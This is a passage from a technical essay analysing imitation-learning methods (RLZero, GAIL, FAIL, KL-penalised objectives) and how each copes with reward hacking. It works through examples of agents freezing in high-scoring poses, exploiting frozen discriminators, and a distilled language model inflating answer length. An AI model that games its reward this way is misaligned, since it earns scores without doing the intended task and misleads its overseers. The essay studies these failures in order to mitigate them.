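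M(s, a, s′) ≈ d(s′) F(s, a, z) · B(s′).

Here d stands for the distribution of states in the recorded data, and z is another list of 128 numbers, which selects one of the model's policies. Putting this into the formula for the return gives

expected return ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ d(s′) B(s′) r(s′).

The sum on the right is the average of reward times features over the data. During training, the model learns a policy for each z that picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If we set z to that average, F · z is the expected return, so the policy is close to optimal for r. For a new reward, we only need to compute a new average.

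The approximation is limited because 128 features can't represent every reward. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes the original forward-backward method as effective only for toy problems and relatively simple locomotion. Pirotta and colleagues warn that errors in the pretrained model may prevent optimal performance even with unlimited demonstrations.

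### The missing penalty

The pretrained agent needs a reward, and Theorem 1 in the RLZero paper derives one from the KL divergence. Let p be the agent's visitation distribution and q the target. Multiplying and dividing by d inside the logarithm gives

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p / q) = Σ p ln(p / d) − Σ p ln(q / d)

and reversing the signs gives

−KL(p‖q) = Eₚ[ln(q / d)] − KL(p‖d)

where Eₚ is the average over the states the agent visits. The term Eₚ[ln(q / d)] is the return for a reward that is high wherever the target spends more time than the data do. The term KL(p‖d) is a penalty for straying from the data. The equation is exact, so an agent that maximised the right-hand side would minimise its divergence from the target.

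Sikchi and colleagues then make three changes:

1. They replace the penalty with the same divergence over pairs of state and action. This is never smaller than the divergence over states, so Theorem 1 states an upper bound on KL(p‖q). The gap between the two depends on how much the agent's actions differ from those in the data, which has nothing to do with the target.
2. They drop the penalty, on the grounds that the pretrained agent can only produce behaviour that the data support.
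3. They replace ln(q / d) with q / d. The logarithm would require a discriminator, trained separately for each instruction, to estimate the ratio. With the plain ratio, d cancels and z becomes Σ d (q / d) B = Σ q B, the average of B over the retrieved frames.

The imitation step averages the features of 32 frames and leaves out the penalty. The penalty was the only part of the objective that was not linear in p, so without it the agent maximises an ordinary fixed reward. The proof of a unique closest distribution no longer applies, because it depends on strict convexity.

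A gait that alternates between two poses shows the difference this makes. Suppose the target is 45 percent first pose, 45 percent second pose and 10 percent anything else, and the shares in the exploration data are 10, 30 and 60 percent. The log ratios of target share to exploration share are ln(0.45 / 0.1) = 1.50, ln(0.45 / 0.3) = 0.41 and ln(0.1 / 0.6) = −1.79. The table compares the target gait with holding either pose forever.

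| Behaviour | Return with ln(q / d) | Return with q / d | KL from the data | KL from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target gait | 0.68 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 0 |
| First pose for ever | 1.50 | 4.50 | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| Second pose for ever | 0.41 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

With the penalty, the gait scores highest, since 0.68 − 0.68 = 0 is greater than 1.50 − 2.30 = −0.80. Without it, the agent does best by freezing in the first pose, whichever form of the ratio we use. The first pose scores higher than the second only because exploration happened to reach it less often. If the data had contained 30 percent first pose and 10 percent second, the agent would freeze in the second pose. The data frequencies cancel when RLZero computes z, but they still determine which behaviour scores highest.

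Without the penalty, the method also loses the main advantage of distribution matching, which is that a rare error in the target stays rare in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the retrieved frames show the nut on the peg 80 percent of the time (A), the gripper holding it in front of the peg 10 percent (B), and the nut on the table 10 percent (C). An agent that matched this target would have a true return of 0.8. Now suppose exploration produced A 20 percent of the time, B 1 percent and C 79 percent. The ratio q / d is then 4 for A, 10 for B and 0.13 for C, so an agent that maximises it always stays at B and has a true return of 0. This is the same failure as with the original VLM reward, although only one retrieved frame in ten was wrong.

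### Why the agent may still walk

These calculations assume that the agent can hold any pose and will find the best policy for its reward. Sikchi and colleagues drop the penalty on the grounds that the agent's behaviour stays within the data, but this doesn't rule out freezing. Behaviour can consist entirely of states found in the data and still be distributed very differently from it. Both poses and the gait occur in the data, yet the penalty would be 2.30 for holding the first pose and 0.68 for the gait.

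The physics of walking offers more protection. A walker's state includes its joint speeds, and a body can't remain in a state where one leg is swinging forward. It has to complete the stride before returning to that state, so the behaviour that collects the most reward may well be a gait. Pirotta and colleagues also rely on the joint speeds to show the direction of movement, since the average of B over the frames doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

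The pretrained agent's limited precision may help too. If B is similar for two poses, their rewards can't differ much, which partly evens out differences in how often exploration reached each pose. The agent also returns only policies it has learned to associate with some z, and a policy that freezes mid-stride may not be among them.

Pirotta and colleagues tested the same q / d reward on tasks whose true rewards are known, unlike those of RLZero's instructions. They classify it as "reward-based imitation" and treat distribution matching as a separate method, which searches for z by gradient descent and takes about three minutes. They also tested giving the agent a goal state slightly ahead in the demonstration and moving that goal forward at every step. The table shows the average true return on four of their 21 tasks, with one demonstration each.

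| Task | q / d reward | Distribution matching | Moving goal | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 836 | 833 | 820 | 979 |
| Run | 281 | 256 | 275 | 846 |
| Loop through the rooms of a maze | 698 | 569 | 818 | 912 |
| Take the long way to a room | −77 | −164 | 544 | 666 |

The walking task rewards forward speed, so an agent frozen in mid-stride, the worst outcome in the gait example, couldn't have earned 836. Running went much worse, but equally so with all three methods, which suggests the pretrained agent limited the results.

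In the last task, the demonstrator reaches a room by the longer of two routes, and the agent gets negative reward for going the other way. A negative return means that the agent mostly ignored the demonstrator's route. Pirotta and colleagues also show a maze path from the q / d method that reaches the demonstrator's goal by a different route, as expected from a reward that depends on where the demonstrator spent time but not on how it got there. Dropping the penalty can't fully explain this, though, because distribution matching did even worse. The moving-goal method did best in the maze because it preserves the order of the demonstration. Pirotta and colleagues note that it can reproduce behaviour, such as cycling over some states, that doesn't maximise any fixed reward on states.

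Pirotta and colleagues also use a different distribution-matching objective from the one in the RLZero paper. They compare the agent's and the demonstrator's future behaviour separately from every state in the demonstration, which RLZero does not do. This lets them tell apart policies that spend the same average time in every state, like the robots circling a table in opposite directions. On average over all tasks, the q / d reward reached 69 percent of the demonstrator's return, compared with 51 percent for a close variant of distribution matching that compares average features. The q / d reward is therefore a sensible shortcut in practice, but it lacks the guarantee that comes with an exact match.

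### Twenty-five instructions

Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero on 25 instructions for four simulated bodies, including "walk like a human", "bunny hop" and "headstand", and ran each instruction with five random seeds. Since such instructions have no true reward, they showed GPT-4o two videos and asked which one the instruction described better. One video always came from the same baseline agent, trained using TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with SigLIP's image-text similarity as the reward.

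| Method | Wins against the opponent | Return with q / d | Video-text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLZero | 83.2% | 295 | 0.933 |
| GenRL | 76.8% | 246 | – |
| Image similarity, IQL | 51.2% | 149 | 0.926 |
| Video similarity, IQL | 44.8% | 119 | 0.936 |
| Video similarity, TD3 | 40.0% | 88 | 0.927 |
| Image similarity, TD3 (the opponent) | – | 115 | 0.908 |

IQL is another learning algorithm, designed for recorded data. InternVideo2 computes the video similarity, which is used both as a training reward and as a measure in the last column. GenRL trains a new agent for every instruction, which takes three to five hours, whereas RLZero needs about 25 seconds, most of which it spends searching for similar images.

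The advantage in quality is less certain. RLZero won 104 of its 125 comparisons and GenRL won 96. This difference could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4o never compared the two methods directly.

GenRL also doesn't fit neatly on the VLM-reward side of the comparison. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe its task as minimising the divergence between the states the agent visits and the states in a generated sequence. They found that training was faster and more stable with a cosine similarity than with KL, so the actual reward is

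r = cos(g(agent's next state), g(next state in the generated sequence))

where both states are internal representations in a learned model of the environment, and g is a layer of that model. The agent might start on the ground while the generated sequence begins in mid-run. GenRL therefore slides the sequence along the agent's path to find the best match before it computes the rewards. It matches a sequence, while RLZero averages its frames, but both imitate video from the same kind of generator. The two methods that imitate a generated video did far better than the four that compare behaviour directly with the sentence.

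Three further experiments varied parts of RLZero:

- Training a discriminator to estimate ln(q / d) gave a win rate of 82.4 percent, nearly the same as the plain ratio. Neither version includes the penalty, so this doesn't test whether dropping it matters.
- Replacing the forward-backward model with another kind of pretrained agent lowered the win rate from 84.2 to 71.6 percent on the 19 instructions tested, a bigger difference than the one between RLZero and GenRL.
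- A network that maps the sentence's embedding straight to z, without generating any frames, won 65.7 percent of comparisons on the Walker body, where the full method won 91.4 percent. Most of the losses came from four instructions. For "run like a human", wins fell from five out of five to one.

RLZero can also start from an existing video and skip the generator. Sikchi and colleagues collected 17 clips from YouTube and AI video tools, including yoga poses and a cat doing a handstand. They compared RLZero with SMODICE, an imitation method that trains a new policy for each clip. With GPT-4o as the judge, RLZero won 80 percent of the comparisons for Stickman and all of them for a three-dimensional humanoid.

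Most of these clips show a single pose, such as a plank or the splits. A reward that favours staying in one state suits such targets, so these clips are an easy test for a reward without the penalty. The humanoid's pretrained agent had also learned from recordings of human movement, which makes human-like behaviour more likely whatever the objective and may explain part of its perfect record. Its return on the q / d measure was between 199.86 and 199.92 for every clip, from running to lying crunches. Returns this close for such different movements suggest that the measure had reached its ceiling.

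### What the scores can show about hacking

GPT-4o's preferences are an imperfect substitute for a true reward. Sikchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such judgements correlated with human ones at up to 79.3 percent, and they randomised the order of the two videos. GPT-4o has given pictures higher grades when irrelevant boxes were drawn on them. But no agent in this experiment was trained on GPT-4o's judgements, so training didn't reward any agent for exploiting its mistakes.

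The choice of instructions is a bigger concern. Sikchi and colleagues write that a key consideration was whether their video model could generate reasonable behaviour for each instruction. This makes sense as a test of the later steps, but the win rate of 83.2 percent is then little evidence of how well RLZero handles instructions where the video model fails. The other methods may have had no particular difficulty with those instructions.

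The q / d measure favours RLZero because it scores agents on the same reward that RLZero gives its pretrained agent. It estimates q / d with a discriminator and adds up the estimates as a reward. The methods that compare behaviour with the sentence were trained on a different reward. The measure also shares the flaw from the gait example, where holding the first pose earns 4.50 and the perfect gait earns 2.72, so an agent can get a higher return without matching the distribution more closely.

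The training data, rather than hacking, could also explain the weak results of VLM rewards. The IQL and TD3 agents learned from fixed recordings of mostly aimless exploration, so they couldn't try out an action to correct a wrong estimate of its value. Agents trained this way may fail even with a perfect reward.

An experiment by Mazzaglia and colleagues suggests that the learning method matters a lot. They trained agents on 14 tasks from fixed recordings that included some purposeful behaviour, and scored them on the true reward, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for an expert. TD3 with InternVideo2's similarity score averaged 0.41. Agents that used a learned model of the environment with the same kind of similarity score averaged 0.70. GenRL, which also uses such a model but imitates a generated sequence, reached 0.80. The switch to a learned model therefore achieved about three quarters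 of GenRL's improvement over TD3 without replacing the VLM reward.

A direct test would give RLZero's pretrained agent the VLM score as its reward. The formula for z accepts any reward, so this would require only another average over the data. Both versions would share the same training data and set of policies, so any difference would come from the reward. The RLZero paper does not include this comparison.

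The last column of the results table comes closest to measuring hacking. IQL agents trained on video similarity had the highest average similarity, at 0.936, but won only 44.8 percent of their comparisons. For "stand in place like a dog", they scored 0.98 and lost all five comparisons. Hacking requires high scores for behaviour that looks wrong, and these trained agents received such scores.

But RLZero reached almost the same average, 0.933, without training on this score, and TD3 agents that did train on it reached only 0.927. If these agents had found serious exploits, their scores would probably be well above RLZero's. It looks more like the scorer rates almost everything highly and the learning algorithms barely improved on those ratings. Sikchi and colleagues also report that the similarity was often high for behaviour that differed greatly from the instruction. They suggest this may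 be due to InternVideo2's limit of eight frames or a mismatch between its video and text embeddings. They did not compare the score with an independent judgement during training, so they didn't measure hacking directly.

### When the target is wrong

Most of RLZero's reported failures occur before the imitation step, when the video model tries to depict the instruction. The video model failed at "kick" for Walker, "bunny hop" for Quadruped, "frontroll" for Cheetah and "raise hands while standing in place" for Stickman. It was also sensitive to how the instruction was worded. Sikchi and colleagues summarise the problem as "What I cannot imagine, I cannot imitate" and expect larger video models to solve it.

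Larger models have not eliminated such failures. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, which generates a video of the task together with the robot's actions. In one example, the robot was told to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. The generated video didn't show the robot drawing, and the real robot followed the video. Imitating the video closely makes this kind of error worse, because the robot also reproduces the video's mistakes.

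Retrieval can fail even when the generated video is good. SigLIP sometimes matched a feature of the background instead of the robot's pose. It also confused body parts that look alike. Walker's head and legs differ only slightly in width, so a frame could match a recorded state with the two swapped. Even perfect imitation of the mismatched states would then produce the wrong behaviour.

Sikchi and colleagues reply that a person can inspect these failures. Someone who watches the generated video and the retrieved frames before the agent moves can often tell that the task will go wrong. This is an advantage over a VLM reward, since a score of 0.9 doesn't show which feature of the scene produced it. Someone has to look at 32 frames for every instruction, but that is much less work than watching a whole training run.

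Inspecting the retrieved frames can't catch every error, though. A frame may look right while its stored state has the wrong joint speeds, and a single camera view can mislead a person too. The frames also don't show how the agent will weight them. In the version of the nut example where one retrieved frame in ten was wrong, a person might reasonably accept the target, but an agent that maximised q / d would spend all its time on the mistake.

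Later work has examined the pretrained agent. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), whose first author also led RLZero, finds that the policies such agents return without further training are often suboptimal, and attributes this to errors in pretraining, in the features and in the choice of z. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), which cites RLZero, proposes another way to build these agents.

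*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) finds that the usual way of choosing z is inherently brittle when the environment's physics differ from those in the training data, for instance because a robot carries an extra load. Keeping the pretrained agent but choosing z for the worst case over a range of possible physics made imitation considerably more robust. In RLZero, a change in physics would not alter the retrieved frames or z, so someone inspecting the frames could not tell that the policy no longer produces the behaviour they show.

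## Learned discriminators and whether they can be exploited

RLZero computes its reward once, before the agent acts. In most other forms of distribution matching, the reward changes throughout training because it comes from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon adapted from a technique for training image generators.

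### The two-player game

GAIL starts with recorded demonstrations, a policy and a discriminator D, and repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records the states and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a small training step towards telling these records from the demonstrations. Its output is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator.
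3. The policy takes a small step towards behaviour that earns more of the reward −ln(1 − D).

(Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the behaviour came from the agent, but the reward is the same.)

The discriminator's training maximises the average of ln D over the demonstrations plus the average of ln(1 − D) over the agent's behaviour. If the demonstrator spends a share d_E of the time on some outcome and the agent spends d_π, that outcome contributes d_E ln D + d_π ln(1 − D), which is largest at

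D = d_E / (d_E + d_π).

The reward is then ln(1 + d_E / d_π), which is high for anything the agent does too rarely and zero for anything the demonstrator never does. When D is optimal for every outcome, the discriminator's objective equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between d_E and d_π, minus a constant. A policy that makes the discriminator's task hardest therefore minimises this divergence.

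### Freezing and retraining

Suppose the target in the nut example is again 80 percent A (the nut is on the peg), 10 percent B (the gripper holds the nut in front of the peg) and 10 percent C (the nut is on the table). The table shows an ideal discriminator's rewards at three points.

| Agent's shares of A, B and C | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.01, 0.89 (early in training) | 2.20 | 2.40 | 0.11 |
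| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 (after a move to B) | 2.20 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 (the target) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If we froze the rewards in the first row, the agent would end up always at B, with a true return of 0, even though the discriminator has made no mistake. B earns the most only because the agent visits it less than A, relative to how often the demonstrator visits each. With retraining, B earns less than A once the agent spends more than 1.25 percent of its time at B. Retraining also corrects real mistakes. If the discriminator overrates a strange posture, the agent produces more of it, and the next training step includes those records as examples of the agent's behaviour.

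The version of RLZero that trains a discriminator to estimate ln(q / d) lacks this protection. The discriminator compares the target with recorded exploration, so the reward function stays the same whatever the agent does.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) directly compared a frozen discriminator with one that was continually retrained. They trained a small language model to imitate GPT-5's chat model, using the discriminator's score as the reward. When they trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were quite unlike the teacher's. When they kept retraining the discriminator, they saw no such hacking over thousands of steps. However, length is only one symptom of hacking, and they chose their final models partly for acceptable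 answer length.

Retraining can also make a discriminator forget how to detect earlier errors. Suppose a language model first invents facts and later switches to refusing questions. A discriminator that trains only on the latest answers gets no more examples of invented facts, so they may start to earn rewards again. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) therefore fills half of each discriminator batch with older comparisons. This improved results by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. A discriminator with accuracy below chance scores the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not, so its rewards are misleading even if it has been trained on the latest answers.

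### What the equilibrium guarantees

The game is in equilibrium when neither network can improve its own objective by changing while the other stays fixed. If the agent can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, this happens when the two visitation distributions are equal and D is 0.5 everywhere. The agent then has nothing left to exploit because every outcome gets the same reward.

This guarantee assumes that:

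- there are finitely many states and actions
- the policy and the discriminator can be any function
- the demonstrator's distribution is known exactly
- both sides reach their optimum.

In practice, GAIL trains neural networks on a few recorded demonstrations, alternating small updates to the policy and the discriminator. Equilibrium then means only that this particular discriminator can't distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's. Adding an entropy bonus to the policy's objective also shifts the optimum slightly away from the demonstrator's behavior.

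The discriminator's input also matters. Suppose it receives pictures from a single camera, in which A and B look identical. It can then compare only their combined share, which is 90 percent in the target. An agent that spends 90 percent of its time at B and 10 percent at C matches the target distribution of pictures exactly, so D is 0.5 for every picture and the game is in equilibrium, even though the agent's true return is 0. Retraining cannot fix this, but a second camera could, as it did for the VLM reward in the reaching experiment.

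Ho and Ermon originally tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, and it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the demonstrator's performance. On the three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 percent. They measured performance with the tasks' true costs, which GAIL didn't use in training, so the agents had not merely fooled the discriminator. But the discriminators received exact states and actions, which are much easier to judge than images.

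### Rewards for long or short episodes

The reward −ln(1 − D) is never negative, so an agent can collect more of it by making an episode last longer. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a small task. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent takes the same route but goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal.

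An ideal discriminator trained on this loop outputs 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, two thirds for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back. The rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the demonstrator's path earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. The discriminator correctly outputs 0 for the step back, which never appears in the demonstrations, but the loop's extra steps still raise the total reward.

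Retraining the discriminator doesn't fix this error, which comes from how the program handles the end of an episode. The program gives no reward after that point, which is equivalent to a reward of zero for having finished, so an agent can lose reward by completing the task. The alternative reward ln D has the opposite problem. It is never positive, so an agent may end the episode early to avoid further penalties.

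Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper with a discriminator that always output 0.5. The robot therefore received the same reward for every step until it fell over, with no information from demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and did better than behavioural cloning. Good results on tasks where survival matters are therefore weaker evidence of successful matching than they seem.

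The same formula failed completely on two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, despite 600 human demonstrations. The paper's remedy treats the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever, and lets the discriminator score that state too. The arm then quickly learned both tasks. In the three-state example, again with an ideal discriminator trained on the loop, going straight to the goal now earns 70.0 and looping earns 69.0.

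### Irrelevant visual details

A discriminator can also tell demonstrations from the agent's behavior by features unrelated to the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. On a task of lifting a red cube, GAIL worked well once they added a rule that ended successful episodes early. They then added two blocks that the robot could ignore. The table shows the best score, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. TRAIL is their proposed remedy.

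| Task | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the red cube | About 165 | About 155 |
| Lift the red cube with two other blocks present | About 30 | About 180 |

The discriminator had memorised the blocks' positions at the start of the 100 demonstrations, so it classified episodes with any other arrangement as the agent's, however well the agent lifted the cube. Two further tests support this explanation. GAIL did much better when Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes from the arrangements in the demonstrations. The discriminator also classified 25 new human demonstrations as the agent's.

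The problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first, the discriminator can recognise the agent most easily by its clumsy movements. Once the agent moves like the demonstrator, only irrelevant details separate the two, and the discriminator comes to depend on them.

TRAIL collects the first ten frames of expert and agent episodes, before much of the task has happened. Any difference between the two sets of frames is probably irrelevant to the task, so the method trains the discriminator not to tell them apart. This relies on someone knowing which frames contain no information about the task. TRAIL also coped with a change in the gripper's colour, which again harmed GAIL.

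I would call most of this stalled learning rather than exploitation.

The agent can't raise its reward through the blocks' starting positions because it doesn't control them. If an agent does control the irrelevant detail, it could produce that detail instead of doing the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that such an agent may converge to states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

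### FAIL

The closest direct comparison between a frozen VLM reward and adversarial matching comes from image generation. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image generator FLUX.1-dev to imitate pictures from a stronger one, Google's Nano Banana Pro, using 13,000 prompts with one Nano Banana Pro picture each. The main discriminator was Qwen3-VL-2B, a small VLM that receives the picture and the prompt.

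The generator was first fine-tuned on the expert pictures in the ordinary way, then trained adversarially against the discriminator. There are two versions of the adversarial stage. FAIL-PD updates the generator using the discriminator's gradients, while FAIL-PG uses only the discriminator's score, as a reward for reinforcement learning.

In the first comparison, the team trained a reward model to prefer expert pictures to the generator's, then froze it. The reward model had the same architecture as the discriminator. Unigen and DPG measure how well pictures follow their prompts, and HPSv3 and UnifiedReward are learned models that score overall quality.

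| Training | Steps | Unigen | DPG | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | – | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 | 3.31 |
| Frozen reward, using gradients | 50 | 59.76 | 81.65 | 10.18 | 3.34 |
| Frozen reward, using gradients | 400 | 57.97 | 80.35 | 8.90 | 3.26 |
| Frozen reward, using scores | 50 | 55.81 | 78.68 | 8.03 | 3.23 |
| FAIL-PD | 400 | 62.17 | 84.14 | 10.82 | 3.39 |
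| FAIL-PG | 400 | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 | 3.44 |

The frozen reward kept rising during training, but all four independent measures fell between steps 50 and 400, which is good evidence of reward hacking. The retrained discriminators used the same expert pictures and avoided it.

The second comparison used HPSv3 itself as the frozen reward, with and without adversarial matching:

| Training | Unigen | DPG | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
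|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, using gradients | 58.50 | 82.15 | 12.21 | 3.43 |
| HPSv3 and FAIL-PD | 60.88 | 84.49 | 12.94 | 3.48 |
| HPSv3, using scores | 61.27 | 84.11 | 12.56 | 3.45 |
| HPSv3 and FAIL-PG | 64.27 | 84.70 | 11.75 | 3.45 |

Ma and colleagues write that Unigen and DPG scores "degrade significantly" when the generator follows HPSv3's gradients alone. Both scores are lower than with FAIL-PD, which reached 62.17 and 84.14, but slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, HPSv3 rose by almost 3 points and Unigen by only 0.28, so the generator gained a lot of reward but hardly got better at following prompts. The sample pictures are a clearer sign of hacking, with oversaturated colours and unnatural fine detail that mostly disappeared when the team added FAIL-PD.

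Adding adversarial matching raised Unigen by 2.4 points in one pair and 3.0 in the other. Some of this gain may come from the expert pictures rather than the discriminator, because FAIL also trains the generator directly on those pictures during adversarial training. The comparison lacks a run that combines HPSv3 with continued ordinary fine-tuning, which would help separate the two effects. All the scores come from models, not human raters. UnifiedReward rated the HPSv3-only pictures above those from FAIL-PD, so it would not have revealed the problem.

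A separate measurement suggests that FAIL-PD did more than fool its discriminator. The team compared generated and expert pictures using features from SigLIP 2, which was not used in training. On one measure of the distance between the two sets, ordinary fine-tuning scored 9.60, while FAIL-PD scored 3.84 after 800 steps and 2.24 after 2,000.

FAIL-PG was less stable. It improved quickly but collapsed after about 450 steps, even though its discriminator kept training. Ma and colleagues suggest that scores alone may not constrain the generator enough. When they skipped pictures that had drifted unusually far from a reference model, they could train for 800 steps without a collapse.

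### Discriminators built on DINO and CLIP

The team also tried a discriminator built on DINOv3, a network that learned visual features from images without captions. With FAIL-PD, training with it gave scores of 60.65 on Unigen and 82.78 on DPG, somewhat below those with the Qwen3-VL discriminator. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because DINOv3 doesn't receive the prompt and its gradients are easier to hack, but they didn't test either explanation. The results were still better than ordinary fine-tuning on all four measures, and with FAIL-PG the choice of discriminator made little difference. The team names CLIP as another option but reports no experiment with it. *FAIL* therefore doesn't show that a generator exploited a DINO or CLIP discriminator.

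An earlier study with human raters is more informative. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained two versions of the generator Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore, a preference scorer built on CLIP. They kept PickScore frozen for one version and, for the other, retrained it to prefer reference pictures whenever the generator's pictures began to outscore them. The two versions scored nearly the same on PickScore, 22.82 and 22.78, but raters preferred the image quality of the one trained with the retrained scorer in 70 percent of comparisons.

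Retraining reduced the exploitation but did not remove it, since raters still found the image quality worse than before any reinforcement learning. Training with a discriminator built on DINOv2 improved quality, beauty and fit with the prompt over the original generator. But Mao and colleagues report that generated pictures outscored the reference pictures throughout training, whereas the two would score the same in an ideal equilibrium. Elsewhere, they treat higher scores for generated pictures as a warning sign of hacking.

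### From pictures to robots

*FAIL* tested only one image generator against frozen rewards, which isn't enough to support a general conclusion about distribution matching. Mao and colleagues found similar results in a second generator, and Ye and colleagues found them in language. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds a discriminator's reward to a task reward for chord accompaniment, so that unrealistic sequences receive less reward. Together, these studies make a fairly good case that retraining a reward against good examples delays or reduces hacking, at least over the training lengths tested.

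Robots are a harder case than image generators. An image generator controls everything in the picture, but a robot can't control the lighting or where the blocks start. Żołna and colleagues suggest that irrelevant details may therefore cause more trouble in robotics. A picture also has no hidden depth or episode length to exploit. And *FAIL* had thousands of expert examples of the kind of output it was meant to produce, while a designer who has only a written instruction must first obtain a target.

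## Rewards held close to a reference distribution

One way to obtain a target is to start from behaviour that is already reasonable and let a reward adjust it. Developers of chatbots commonly do this, and some developers of image generators do too. They begin with a policy that imitates existing data, then maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from that starting policy, which serves as the reference. With the KL divergence as the penalty, the objective is

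Σ p r − β KL(p‖p₀)

where p is the agent's distribution, p₀ is the reference distribution, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a chatbot or an image generator, p is a distribution over finished texts or pictures. In the nut example, it is the visitation distribution.

### From a penalty to a target

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this objective is a form of distribution matching. Define a target

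t = p₀ exp(r / β) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀ exp(r / β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β ln(t / p₀) + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the reference cancels:

Σ p r − β KL(p‖p₀) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖t).

Because β ln Z doesn't depend on what the agent does, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from t. If the agent can reach t, then t is its only best distribution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same uniqueness proof and assumes that Z is finite, which is always true when there are finitely many outcomes and their rewards are finite.

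RLZero drops a penalty of this kind. If the reference is the recorded exploration d, the reward is ln(q / d) and β = 1, then the target is d × (q / d) = q, the distribution of retrieved frames. Dropping the penalty is equivalent to letting β shrink to zero.

Korbak and colleagues asked why the penalty works so well for language models. Without it, the optimal language model would repeat the single highest-scoring text forever, even if the reward were perfect. They argue that the method succeeds because it matches a target distribution, since reward maximisation alone degrades the text, while other methods that match a target work well without reinforcement learning. This is a good argument that matching preserves fluency and variety. But they also distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to approximate the right one, and both can happen even when the optimum is unique.

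### A unique optimum that still hacks

Suppose the reference policy has the nut on the peg 30 percent of the time (A), holds it in front of the peg 10 percent (B) and leaves it on the table 60 percent (C). The VLM scores for A, B and C are again 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows the unique optimum for several penalty strengths. The true return is the share of time spent in A.

| β | A | B | C | VLM return |
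|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 34% | 4% | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 47% | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 98% | 0% | 0.90 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the VLM return keeps rising, while the true return climbs to 0.62 and then falls towards zero. This fall is reward hacking, and below a β of about 0.05 the agent does worse than the reference policy. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in experiments on language models.

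At β = 0.1, an agent that always puts the nut on the peg earns 0.68 after the penalty. The optimal mixture earns 0.74 and involves spending almost half the time at B, because the target includes the VLM's mistake about B.

B becomes more common than A once β is smaller than

(score of B − score of A) / ln(reference share of A / reference share of B).

Here the threshold is 0.1 / ln 3, or 0.09. If B were a hundred times rarer in the reference, the threshold would only drop to 0.018, because it depends on the logarithm of B's rarity. A small scoring error is less dangerous. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a good output has a reference share of 49 percent and a score of 0.62, while a bad one has a share of 2 percent and a score of 0.64. The bad output overtakes the good one only when β is below about 0.006.

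If a VLM outputs only yes or no and gives yes to both A and B, the ratio of their probabilities stays at three to one for every β. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches 75 percent A and 25 percent B, the same distribution we would get by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every rejected attempt. Korbak and colleagues list such filtering among the ways to approximate a target. A coarse reward can therefore be safer than a finely graded one that scores B slightly above A.

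We can also build the target explicitly from rewards. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, sample several answers to each question, give each answer a target share proportional to the exponential of its reward, and train the language model both to match those shares and to earn reward. On a set of optimisation puzzles, this raised solution quality from 40.1 to 43.9 percent. A program checked those answers exactly, but if a VLM scored them instead, the target would include the VLM's mistakes.

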